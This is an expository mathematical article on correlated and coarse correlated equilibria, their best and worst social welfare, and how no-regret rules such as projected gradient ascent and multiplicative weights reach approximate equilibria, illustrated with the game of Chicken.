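# Gradient and no-regret algorithms for approximate correlated equilibria, and the social welfare they can guarantee

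## Games, correlated equilibrium, regret and welfare

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others do. In a correlated equilibrium, one of its standard ideas, a shared source of randomness privately suggests an action to each player, and no player does better by choosing a different one. Aumann (1974) introduced the idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. The name comes from a paper by Rosenthal from the same year, according to a review by Forges and Ray (2024) that has the same title as Aumann's paper.

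Later work connected correlated equilibrium to learning. When players repeat the same game and adjust by simple rules, such as shifting a little probability towards actions that have done well, the record of their joint play comes close to a correlated equilibrium or a weaker form of one. But a game can have many such equilibria, and the players' total payoff can vary a lot between them. Convergence therefore leaves open how good the equilibrium is and whether extra computation could steer play to a better one.

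### Games, social welfare and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has $n$ players, numbered $p = 1, \dots, n$, each with $m$ actions. The number of actions may differ between players, but a common $m$ keeps the formulas short. A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ contains one action for each player, so there are $m^n$ joint actions. We write $a_{-p}$ for the actions of everyone except $p$, and $u_p(a)$ for player $p$'s payoff. The social welfare of a joint action is the sum of all payoffs, $w(a) = \sum_p u_p(a)$, and the social welfare of a probability distribution $x$ over joint actions is the expected welfare $w(x) = \sum_a x(a)\,w(a)$.

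The sum of payoffs measures a common good only if a unit of payoff to one player is comparable with a unit to another. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* that, even without this comparability, maximising the sum over correlated equilibria selects one that no other correlated equilibrium can improve on for one player without hurting another.

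A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the players randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the joint strategy is called a product profile. A Nash equilibrium is a product profile in which no player gains by changing her strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one.

The running example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards the same crossing, and each can yield or dare. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

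| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver yields, a driver gets 7 by daring and 6 by yielding. If the other driver dares, a driver gets 2 by yielding and 0 by daring. So (yield, dare) and (dare, yield) are both Nash equilibria, each with welfare 9. In a third Nash equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the other driver yields with probability $q$, yielding has an expected payoff of $6q + 2(1-q)$ and daring has $7q$. A driver will randomise only if these are equal, which happens at $q = 2/3$. Each driver's expected payoff is then $4\tfrac{2}{3}$, so welfare is about 9.33, and they crash with probability $1/9$. The highest welfare is 12, at (yield, yield), but this is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain 1 by daring.

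### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose now that a mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $x$ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player $p$ the component $a_p$ and nothing else. The recommendation is informative, because a driver who hears "yield" can revise her estimate of what the other driver heard. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if, for every action $i$ that the mediator might recommend to player $p$, no other action $j$ has a higher expected payoff given that recommendation, as long as the others follow theirs. Multiplying that conditional comparison by the probability of the recommendation leaves an inequality that is linear in $x$:

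$$\sum_{a_{-p}} x(i, a_{-p})\,\bigl[u_p(j, a_{-p}) - u_p(i, a_{-p})\bigr] \le 0 \qquad \text{for every player } p \text{ and all actions } i, j.$$

Each of these is an incentive constraint, and there are $nm(m-1)$ of them, excluding the trivial case $i = j$. Because the constraints are linear, the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), so any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is another. The polytope is never empty, since every Nash equilibrium belongs to it. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from their own recommendation, and every action they play with positive probability is already a best reply.

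Aumann (1987) used the Chicken payoffs above to show that correlation can improve on Nash equilibrium, in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. A mediator picks (yield, yield), (yield, dare) or (dare, yield) with probability 1/3 each and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring is worth 7 and yielding 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth 4 and daring 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects 5. No average of the three Nash equilibria gives both drivers that much.

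Correlated equilibrium does not require an actual mediator. In the 1974 formulation, the players observe private signals about the state of the world and act on them. Forges and Ray explain that a mediator who sends only recommendations can sustain any distribution of play that the players can sustain with such signals. In 1987 Aumann showed that if the players start from a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what she knows, then the distribution of their play is a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray also recount a result of Brandenburger and Dekel that, without the common prior, the same kind of reasoning supports only correlated rationalizability, a looser condition on which actions a player might reasonably choose. Players can also reach equilibrium by learning, which requires no shared prior, only that they keep track of their payoffs.

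Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, opened the way to a weaker condition. Here a player must decide whether to go along with the mediator before hearing any recommendation, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. A distribution that survives this test is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE):

$$\sum_{a} x(a)\,\bigl[u_p(j, a_{-p}) - u_p(a)\bigr] \le 0 \qquad \text{for every player } p \text{ and every action } j.$$

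There are only $nm$ of these constraints. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, distinguishes the two concepts by when a player can deviate, which is after the recommendation for a CE and before it for a CCE. Summing the CE constraints for a given $j$ over all recommendations $i$ gives the CCE constraint for $j$, so every CE is a CCE. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same inclusion, since a CE rules out profitable deviations even for a player who has already seen her recommendation. Forges and Ray trace the word "coarse" to a 2004 book by Young. By then, researchers on learning had rediscovered the same set and named it after Hannan, whose work on repeated decisions dates from 1957.

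In Chicken, as in any game with two actions per player, CE and CCE coincide. A driver who always yields departs from the mediator's plan only when the plan was for her to dare, so the CCE constraint against "always yield" is the same as the CE constraint against replacing "dare" with "yield". *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) counts the CE and CCE constraints in general and finds that the two numbers are equal exactly when every player has two actions.

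Three actions are enough to pull them apart. Forges and Ray reproduce this example from Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top gives player 1 a higher payoff than Bottom whatever player 2 does. Once Bottom is eliminated, Left is always best for player 2, and Top is then best for player 1. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (Top, Left), with welfare 6. Suppose instead that a mediator draws one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. Each player then expects 4. A player who commits to a fixed action before hearing a recommendation expects at most 8/3, so the distribution is a CCE, with welfare 8. It is not a CE because player 1, on hearing "Bottom", knows that player 2 has heard "Right" and can switch to Top for 4 instead of 2. In this game, then,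 some CCEs have higher welfare than any CE, and in other games some also have lower welfare.

### The best and the worst equilibrium

Write $w^*$ for the highest social welfare of any exact correlated equilibrium. Welfare and incentive constraints are both linear in $x$, so $w^*$ is the value of a linear program:

$$w^* = \max_x \sum_a x(a)\,w(a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a_{-p}} x(i, a_{-p})\bigl[u_p(j, a_{-p}) - u_p(i, a_{-p})\bigr] \le 0 \ \text{ for all } p, i, j, \qquad \sum_a x(a) = 1, \qquad x(a) \ge 0.$$

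Minimising over the same constraints yields the worst CE. For Chicken, let $x_{YD}$ be the probability that player 1 yields and player 2 dares, and so on for the other cells. The program has four unknowns, the objective is $12x_{YY} + 9x_{YD} + 9x_{DY}$, and the incentive constraints reduce to

$$x_{YY} \le 2x_{YD}, \qquad x_{YY} \le 2x_{DY}, \qquad 2x_{DD} \le x_{DY}, \qquad 2x_{DD} \le x_{YD}.$$

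The pair of inequalities with $x_{YY}$ ensures that a driver told to yield does not gain by daring. Adding them gives $x_{YY} \le x_{YD} + x_{DY}$, so (yield, yield) has probability at most 1/2 and welfare is at most $9 + 3 \cdot \tfrac12 = 10.5$. The distribution $(x_{YY}, x_{YD}, x_{DY}, x_{DD}) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$ achieves this bound, so $w^* = 10.5$. The pair with $x_{DD}$ limits the probability of a crash to a quarter of $x_{YD} + x_{DY}$. Welfare is lowest, at 7.2, when (yield, yield) has probability 0 and a crash has its maximum probability, 1/5.

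| Distribution | (yield, yield) | (yield, dare) | (dare, yield) | (dare, dare) | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst CE | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 7.2 |
| A pure Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 9.33 |
| Best CE | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Highest welfare, not an equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, map all the symmetric correlated equilibria of this game and find the same maximum, 5.25 for each driver. Their payoff formula gives a minimum of 3.6 each. This worst CE has a lower total payoff than every Nash equilibrium. In it, a driver told to dare faces a one-in-three chance of a crash and is indifferent between obeying and yielding. It is still a CE because the definition requires only that no driver can gain by disobeying.

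How far a mediator can push towards (yield, yield) depends on the payoffs. Let a crash pay $a$, yielding to a daring driver $b$, mutual yielding $c$ and successful daring $d$, with $a < b < c < d$. Forges and Ray report that, when $b + d < 2c$, the best CE puts probability

$$\frac{d-c}{(b-a) + 2(d-c)}$$

on each of the two cells where one driver dares, and the rest on mutual yielding. The numerator is the temptation to dare. With the payoffs above the formula gives $1/(2+2) = 1/4$. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use a version of Chicken that pays 4 for mutual yielding, 5 and 1 when one driver dares, and 0 for a crash. Disobedience costs relatively less there, the probability rises to 1/3, and the best CE is an even split over the three safe cells.

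In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, total welfare is the same at every outcome, and Seven proves that each player's payoff is also the same in every CE. Moulin and Vial identified a broader class, strategically zero-sum games, in which correlation cannot improve on a Nash equilibrium that uses every action. Forges and Ray add Liu's result that when firms with constant marginal costs choose quantities under linear demand, the only CE is the Nash equilibrium. For a class of games that includes duopoly and the provision of public goods, however, they cite work by Moulin and co-authors in which CE cannot improve on Nash but coarse equilibria can do so substantially. Whether correlation can improve welfare can thus depend on whether one adopts correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

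### Approximate equilibrium

Learning rules reach equilibrium only up to an error, and the usual measure of the error is the gain that a player could still make by deviating. A distribution is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE if no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ in expectation by committing to a fixed action. It is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE if no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by applying a replacement rule $f$, which assigns to each recommended action the action to play instead:

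$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim x}\bigl[u_p(f(a_p), a_{-p}) - u_p(a)\bigr] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every player } p \text{ and every rule } f.$$

The size of $\varepsilon$ means something only relative to the payoffs, which is why most proofs rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, use a weaker definition, which requires only that replacing any single action $i$ with another action $j$ gain at most $\varepsilon$. The two definitions agree at $\varepsilon = 0$, but for positive $\varepsilon$ a rule that combines $m$ replacements can gain up to $m\varepsilon$ under the weaker one. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, argue that the weaker definition is too easy to satisfy when there are many actions. If the probability is spread evenly over $k$ joint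 actions in which all players choose the same action number, each recommendation occurs with probability $1/k$. In any game with payoffs between 0 and 1, no single replacement can then gain more than $1/k$.

The following example attains the full factor of $m$. Let player 1 earn 1 if her action number is one higher than player 2's (counting 1 as the successor of $m$) and 0 otherwise, and let the mediator recommend the same uniformly random number to both. Replacing a single recommended number with the next one gains player 1 $1/m$, while replacing every recommended number with the next one gains her 1, the whole range of payoffs. Error bounds from papers that use different definitions therefore have to be converted before they can be compared.

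Allowing approximate equilibria can also raise the achievable welfare. If each driver in Chicken is willing to forgo a gain of up to $\varepsilon$, in the original payoff units, the mediator can recommend (yield, yield) with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. The best achievable welfare is then $10.5 + 1.5\varepsilon$, which reaches the unconstrained maximum of 12 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The welfare of an approximate equilibrium can therefore exceed $w^*$, so a welfare figure means little without its $\varepsilon$.

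An approximate coarse equilibrium can consist of a small number of equally weighted joint actions. Babichenko and colleagues draw $k$ joint actions at random from an exact CCE and give them equal weight. The chance that a player gains $\varepsilon$ or more against the sample by switching to a particular fixed action is at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $nm$ such deviations, so any $k$ above $2(\ln m + \ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ leaves a positive chance that no deviation gains that much. For 100 players with two actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1,060 joint actions.

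The same sampling can fail for CE. Their counterexample is matching pennies, a two-player zero-sum coin game, in which each player also names a number from 1 to $m$ that doesn't affect payoffs. The mediator recommends a common random number and independent coin sides, which is an exact CE. But in a sample of $m$ draws, about 37 percent of the draws have a number that occurs nowhere else in the sample, and a player who is recommended such a number can infer which side the opponent will show.

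### Regret

Regret applies the same comparisons to a history of play. Suppose the players choose joint actions $a^1, \dots, a^T$ over $T$ rounds. Player $p$'s external regret is how much more she would have earned by playing the single best fixed action in every round:

$$\max_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u_p(j, a^t_{-p}) - u_p(a^t)\bigr].$$

Her swap regret is how much more she would have earned by applying the best replacement rule to everything she did:

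$$\max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u_p(f(a^t_p), a^t_{-p}) - u_p(a^t)\bigr].$$

Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, illustrate replacing one action with another through an investor who wishes she had bought Microsoft each time she bought IBM. They distinguish swap regret from internal regret, which allows only one such replacement, and note that with $m$ actions swap regret is at most $m$ times internal regret. The two definitions of an approximate CE differ in the same way.

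Giving each round weight $1/T$ turns the history into a probability distribution. Under this distribution, the largest average external regret among the players is the largest gain any player could get from a fixed action, and the largest average swap regret is the largest gain from a replacement rule. Low external regret therefore yields an approximate CCE, and low swap regret yields an approximate CE. The two regrets can differ in sign on the same history. If the players cycle through the three diagonal cells of the Moulin–Vial game, player 1 averages 4 per round and no fixed action would have earned more than 8/3, so her external regret is negative. Her swap regret grows by 2/3 per round, because Top would have given her 2 more in every round in which she played Bottom.

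Regret holds the other players' past actions fixed, without accounting for how they would have responded had player $p$ behaved differently. This limits it as a guide to what a far-sighted player should do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, treats the absence of regret as a sort of lower bound on rationality that best-responding players meet automatically and simple algorithms can also meet.

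### The size of the linear program

For two players, the linear program finds a welfare-maximizing CE efficiently. Hartline contrasts this with Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method exists under standard assumptions, even in two-player games. With many players, the program becomes too large because it has one variable for each of the $m^n$ joint actions. A game with 100 players and two actions each has only 200 incentive constraints but about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ variables. Barman and Ligett observe that some optimal CE is at a corner of the polytope and gives positive probability to a number of joint actions that is only polynomial in $n$ and $m$. In this example 201 joint actions are enough, but finding them is difficult.

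Writing down the payoffs of an arbitrary game of that size is infeasible, so research concentrates on succinct games, whose payoffs have a short description although the number of joint actions is exponential. In a symmetric game, for instance, a player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many others chose each action. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden estimate that such a game takes about $n^m$ numbers to describe instead of $m^n$, or a million instead of roughly $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 100 players and three actions. They give polynomial-time algorithms for finding some CE in many classes of succinct games, though finding the best one is NP-hard in most of those classes. Simple learning rules avoid listing the joint actions, since a player who wants low external regret needs only a running total for each of her own $m$ actions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden remarked in 2008, however,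 that no way was known to use such rules to optimise over the set of equilibria.

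## Convergence proofs: from low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Learning rules adjust probabilities, so the link between regret and equilibrium needs a version for players who randomise. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In round $t$, each player $p$ plays a mixed strategy $s_p^t$, independently of the others. Write $g_p^t(j)$ for the expected payoff of her action $j$ against the strategies the others use in that round. These $m$ numbers form her payoff vector $g_p^t$, and her expected payoff in the round is the weighted average $\langle s_p^t, g_p^t\rangle = \sum_j s_p^t(j)\,g_p^t(j)$. Her external regret after $T$ rounds is then

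$$R_p = \max_j \sum_{t=1}^T \bigl[g_p^t(j) - \langle s_p^t, g_p^t\rangle\bigr].$$

Each round contributes one product profile. Giving all $T$ of them equal weight yields a distribution over joint actions, the average of the joint play:

$$\bar x(a) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T s_1^t(a_1)\, s_2^t(a_2) \cdots s_n^t(a_n).$$

**Theorem.** If every player's external regret after $T$ rounds is at most $R$, then $\bar x$ is an $(R/T)$-approximate CCE.

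*Proof.* Fix a player $p$ and an action $j$. To draw a joint action from $\bar x$, pick a round $t$ uniformly at random and let every player draw independently from the strategy she used in that round. Player $p$'s expected gain from committing to $j$ is therefore the average of her gains over the rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar x}\bigl[u_p(j,a_{-p}) - u_p(a)\bigr] = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl[g_p^t(j) - \langle s_p^t, g_p^t\rangle\bigr] \le \frac{R_p}{T} \le \frac{R}{T}.$$

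This holds for every player and every action, which is the definition of an $(R/T)$-approximate CCE. ∎

Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Learning in games*, and *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) prove the same statement for more general families of deviations. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) credits the result to a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire.

As with a history of single actions, a player's average regret equals her largest gain from a fixed action, so the converse also holds. Hartline states that play has no external regret if and only if its distribution is a CCE. The error depends on the largest regret among the players. The average across players could hide a large positive regret because, as *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) points out, some players may have negative regret. Each player's regret limits her own gain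 from deviating whatever the others do, so if one player in a hundred learns badly, the CCE constraints of the other 99 still hold.

### Average joint play, last round, average strategies

The theorem applies only to $\bar x$, the average of the joint play. If the drivers in Chicken alternate between (yield, dare) and (dare, yield), this average puts probability 1/2 on each of these cells. Each driver earns 4.5 per round, while always yielding would earn 4 and always daring 3.5, so neither has any regret. If each driver instead independently plays their own average strategy, which yields half the time, they crash with probability 1/4 and each expects 3.75. Either would gain 0.25 by always yielding, and welfare falls from 9 to 7.5. Averaging each player separately discards the correlation, which came entirely from both drivers switching in the same rounds.

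Two-player zero-sum games are the exception. Farina proves that in these games the two players' average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of at most the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$.

The last round can also be far from equilibrium. Hartline describes two players in a modified rock-paper-scissors who take turns best-responding to each other and cycle through the same six pairs of actions forever. The average of their play is a correlated equilibrium, though in every round one of them would rather have played something else. Gradient methods can behave similarly. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* studies two-player, two-action zero-sum games in which both players follow the payoff gradient with a constant step. Their strategies move away from the Nash equilibrium, and both players randomise in only finitely many rounds. Their regret still grows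 more slowly than $T$, so the average of their play converges.

A mediator can implement $\bar x$ without listing joint actions. It stores the $T$ profiles, picks one at random, draws each player's action from it and sends the recommendations. With 100 players, ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the mediator stores ten million probabilities, compared with $10^{100}$ for an arbitrary distribution over joint actions. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*, call a uniform mixture of $k$ product profiles $k$-sparse. A 1-sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium, so learners need more than one profile to reach a CCE that is not a Nash equilibrium.

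The theorem reduces the problem to one player at a time. Each player needs a rule that keeps her regret small against any sequence of payoff vectors, since she cannot control what the others do. Hartline shows that every rule that picks actions without randomising fails, including the obvious one of playing whichever action has the best record so far. An opponent who can predict her choice can make it pay 0 and every other action pay 1, so she earns nothing while some fixed action earns at least half the maximum. Both rules below avoid this by shifting probability gradually between actions.

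### Projected gradient ascent

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studies decisions that people must make before they know the value of each option, such as how much a factory or farm should produce before prices are known. In a repeated game, its algorithm is projected gradient ascent, and Zinkevich showed that a player who uses it has vanishing average regret whatever the other players do.

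A player's expected payoff $\langle s, g^t\rangle$ is linear in her own mixed strategy $s$, so its gradient is the payoff vector $g^t$. (We omit the subscript $p$ while discussing a single player.) In each round she does the following.

1. She draws an action from her current strategy $s^t$.
2. She observes the payoff vector $g^t$.
3. She adds $\eta\, g^t(j)$ to the probability of each action $j$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size.
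4. The result usually sums to more than 1, so she replaces it with the nearest valid mixed strategy, which becomes $s^{t+1}$.

We find the nearest strategy by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the entries sum to 1. For example, if $s^t = (0.7, 0.28, 0.02)$, $g^t = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the step gives $(1, 0.28, 0.02)$. Subtracting 0.14 and setting the negative entry to zero gives $(0.86, 0.14, 0)$, so an action's probability can fall to exactly zero.

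The regret bound follows from tracking the distance to a fixed strategy $q$. Projection onto the set of mixed strategies never moves a point further from a member of that set. Hence

$$\|s^{t+1}-q\|^2 \le \|s^t + \eta g^t - q\|^2 = \|s^t-q\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g^t, q - s^t\rangle + \eta^2\|g^t\|^2.$$

Rearranging isolates the payoff that the player lost by not playing $q$ in that round:

$$\langle g^t, q-s^t\rangle \le \frac{\|s^t-q\|^2-\|s^{t+1}-q\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g^t\|^2.$$

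A round in which she does much worse than $q$ therefore moves her closer to $q$, and she can only come so much closer. Summed over the rounds, the distance terms cancel except for the first and last. The squared distance between two mixed strategies is at most 2, and a vector of $m$ payoffs between 0 and 1 has squared length at most $m$. Letting $q$ be the best fixed action gives

$$R_p \le \frac1\eta + \frac{\eta m T}{2}, \qquad\text{and with } \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{mT}}, \qquad R_p \le \sqrt{2mT}.$$

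Dividing the regret bound by $T$ shows that the error of the CCE is at most $\sqrt{2m/T}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ after $2m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $m = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 200,000 rounds with a step size of 0.001.

The step size depends on $T$. A player who does not know how long the game will last can run the rule in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, resetting the step size for each block. The regret bounds for the blocks add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known $T$.

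### Multiplicative weights

The second rule starts from the uniform strategy and multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them:

$$s^{t+1}(j) = \frac{s^t(j)\,e^{\eta g^t(j)}}{\sum_i s^t(i)\,e^{\eta g^t(i)}}.$$

Applying this update repeatedly makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\eta G^t(j)}$, where $G^t(j)$ is the total payoff that action $j$ would have earned so far. With the numbers from the gradient example, the update gives about $(0.759, 0.225, 0.016)$. The third action loses a fifth of its probability, but multiplicative weights never reduces an action's probability to zero.

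Here the proof follows the quantity $\Phi^t = \ln\sum_j e^{\eta G^t(j)}$, a smoothed version of the best running total. At the start all totals are zero and $\Phi^0 = \ln m$. In round $t$ it rises by

$$\Phi^t-\Phi^{t-1} = \ln \sum_j s^t(j)\,e^{\eta g^t(j)} \le \eta\langle s^t,g^t\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the exponential of a random quantity that lies between 0 and 1. At the end, $\Phi^T$ is at least $\eta G^T(j)$ for every action $j$, since the sum inside the logarithm includes that action's term. Combining the start, the increases and the end,

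$$\eta\, G^T(j) \le \ln m + \eta\sum_t\langle s^t,g^t\rangle + \frac{\eta^2T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_p \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With the step size $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln m/T}$, the bound becomes $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$. Reaching an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE now takes $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For $m=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 11,500 rounds with a step size of 0.04.

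Hartline states the bound with a larger constant, as $2\sqrt{T\ln m}$, and so do Li, Wang and Zhang (2025) in *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games*. The same example would then need about 92,000 rounds. The smaller constant is the best possible against arbitrary payoffs when $T$ and $m$ are large. If a fair coin sets each action's payoff to 0 or 1 in each round, every rule earns $T/2$ on average, while the best of the $m$ actions earns about $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ more. Payoffs are less adversarial than this when the players all learn from each other, and *Cautious Optimism* (2025) is one of several methods that use the difference to reduce the error at nearly the rate $1/T$.

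Neither bound depends on the number of players. A game with two players and a game with a thousand need the same number of rounds if every player has ten actions, though each round takes more computation when there are more players.

### Both rules as mirror descent

Gradient ascent and multiplicative weights are the same procedure with two different notions of distance. Mirror descent starts from a strictly convex function $h$ on mixed strategies and measures how far $z$ is from $s$ by the Bregman divergence, the amount by which $h(z)$ exceeds the straight-line extrapolation of $h$ from $s$:

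$$B_h(z,s) = h(z)-h(s)-\langle\nabla h(s),z-s\rangle.$$

The player then picks the strategy with the best trade-off between last round's payoffs and distance from her current strategy:

$$s^{t+1} = \arg\max_{z}\;\bigl\{\eta\langle g^t,z\rangle - B_h(z,s^t)\bigr\}.$$

With $h(s)=\tfrac12\|s\|^2$, the divergence is $\tfrac12\|z-s\|^2$. Completing the square turns the maximisation into finding the strategy nearest to $s^t+\eta g^t$, which is projected gradient ascent. With $h(s)=\sum_j s(j)\ln s(j)$, the negative entropy, the divergence between two mixed strategies is $\sum_j z(j)\ln\bigl(z(j)/s(j)\bigr)$. Maximising with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 gives $z(j)$ proportional to $s^t(j)e^{\eta g^t(j)}$, which is multiplicative weights. Chen and Lu (2014) use this family to analyse both rules at once in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games with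 Splittable Flows*. Princeton's lecture notes *ORF523* (2013) call the two choices of $h$ the "ball" and "simplex" setups.

One regret bound covers both cases:

$$R_p \le \frac{B_h(q,s^1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\|g^t\|_*^2,$$

where $q$ is the best fixed action. The size $\|g^t\|_*$ is the ordinary length of the payoff vector for gradient ascent and its largest entry in absolute value for multiplicative weights. This is where the $m$ and the $\ln m$ come from. A vector of $m$ entries, each of moderate size, can be long even though no single entry is large. Multiplicative weights pays instead through the first term, since the entropy divergence from the uniform strategy to a single action is $\ln m$.

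The general bound also shows that the gap between 200,000 and 11,500 rounds comes partly from looseness in the first analysis. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff changes neither rule's choices, but it cuts the squared length of the payoff vector to at most $m/4$. Starting gradient ascent from the uniform strategy cuts the squared distance to the best action from 2 to $1-1/m$. With both changes, gradient ascent's regret is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{(m-1)T}$. The same subtraction turns the general bound for multiplicative weights into exactly $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$. The table gives the number of rounds that is enough to guarantee $\varepsilon=0.01$.

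| Actions per player | Gradient ascent, bound $\sqrt{2mT}$ | Gradient ascent, bound $\tfrac12\sqrt{(m-1)T}$ | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 3,466 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 22,500 | 11,513 |
| 1,000 | 20,000,000 | 2,497,500 | 34,539 |

Gradient ascent has the better guarantee for two or three actions. With four or more, multiplicative weights has the better guarantee, and with a thousand it needs about 70 times fewer rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, so in a particular game either rule may reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium sooner.

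### What the players observe, and simulating them centrally

To use either rule, player $p$ must observe $g_p^t$ after each round, which gives the expected payoff of each of her actions against the strategies the others just used. She doesn't need to know the others' payoffs, how they learn or how many of them there are. Farina calls this the canonical learning setup, and *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) requires the same feedback in its version of the theorem.

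Players usually see the actions that others took, not the probabilities behind them. A player who knows her own payoff table can use $u_p(j,a^t_{-p})$, the payoff of action $j$ against those actions. The regret bounds still apply because they hold for any sequence of payoff vectors. Her own random draws add some noise, so the history of actions is a CCE with a slightly larger error. By the same kind of concentration bound that Babichenko and colleagues used for sampling, the extra error is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(nm/\delta)/T}$ for all players at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound depends on the number of players only through the logarithm.

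Learning is slower when a player sees only the payoff of the action she took. In the standard method, which Hartline describes, the player estimates the payoffs of all her actions by dividing the observed payoff by the probability with which she chose that action and recording zero for the others. She also plays a random action every so often so that no probability gets too small. The estimates are correct on average but noisy. Hartline quotes a regret bound of $2.63\sqrt{m\ln m/T}$ per round for a refined version, under which a player with ten actions needs about 1.6 million rounds to guarantee an expected average regret of 0.01. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) extends the gradient method to the same limited feedback.

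The players need not exist at all. A central solver that wants a CCE can simulate all of them, provided it can compute the payoff vectors. In general the expected payoff of one action is a sum over the $m^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' actions, but many succinct games have a shortcut. Suppose that 100 drivers each choose one of ten roads, and that the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers take it. The drivers randomise independently, so the solver can build up the distribution of the number on a road by adding drivers one at a time. If $P_k(\ell)$ is the probability that $\ell$ of the first $k$ drivers take the road, and driver $k$ takes it with probability $r_k$, then

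$$P_k(\ell) = (1-r_k)\,P_{k-1}(\ell) + r_k\,P_{k-1}(\ell-1).$$

Computing one expected delay this way takes about 10,000 multiplications. Doing so for all 1,000 combinations of driver and road in each of 11,500 rounds of multiplicative weights takes around $10^{11}$ multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this in a few minutes, even though the game has $10^{100}$ joint actions.

If even this shortcut is unavailable, the solver can draw one joint action per round and look up what each player would have earned from each alternative, which takes $nm$ look-ups per round. Li and colleagues put the total at roughly $nm/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and give a quantum algorithm that replaces $m$ with $\sqrt m$ but has a somewhat worse dependence on $\varepsilon$.

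### Gradient ascent on Chicken

Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the probabilities with which the two drivers yield. Against a driver who yields with probability $y_2$, yielding beats daring by $2-3y_2$. With two actions, projection splits this difference evenly, and the gradient step becomes

$$y_1 \leftarrow y_1 + \frac{\eta}{2}(2-3y_2), \qquad y_2 \leftarrow y_2+\frac{\eta}{2}(2-3y_1),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Take $\eta = 0.1$ in the original payoff units. Away from the cut-offs, each round multiplies the distance of $y_1+y_2$ from $4/3$ by 0.85 and multiplies the difference $y_1-y_2$ by 1.15.

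If both drivers start at 0.5, the difference stays zero. Both probabilities rise towards 2/3, the mixed Nash equilibrium, which has welfare 9.33. They reach 0.66 after 20 rounds.

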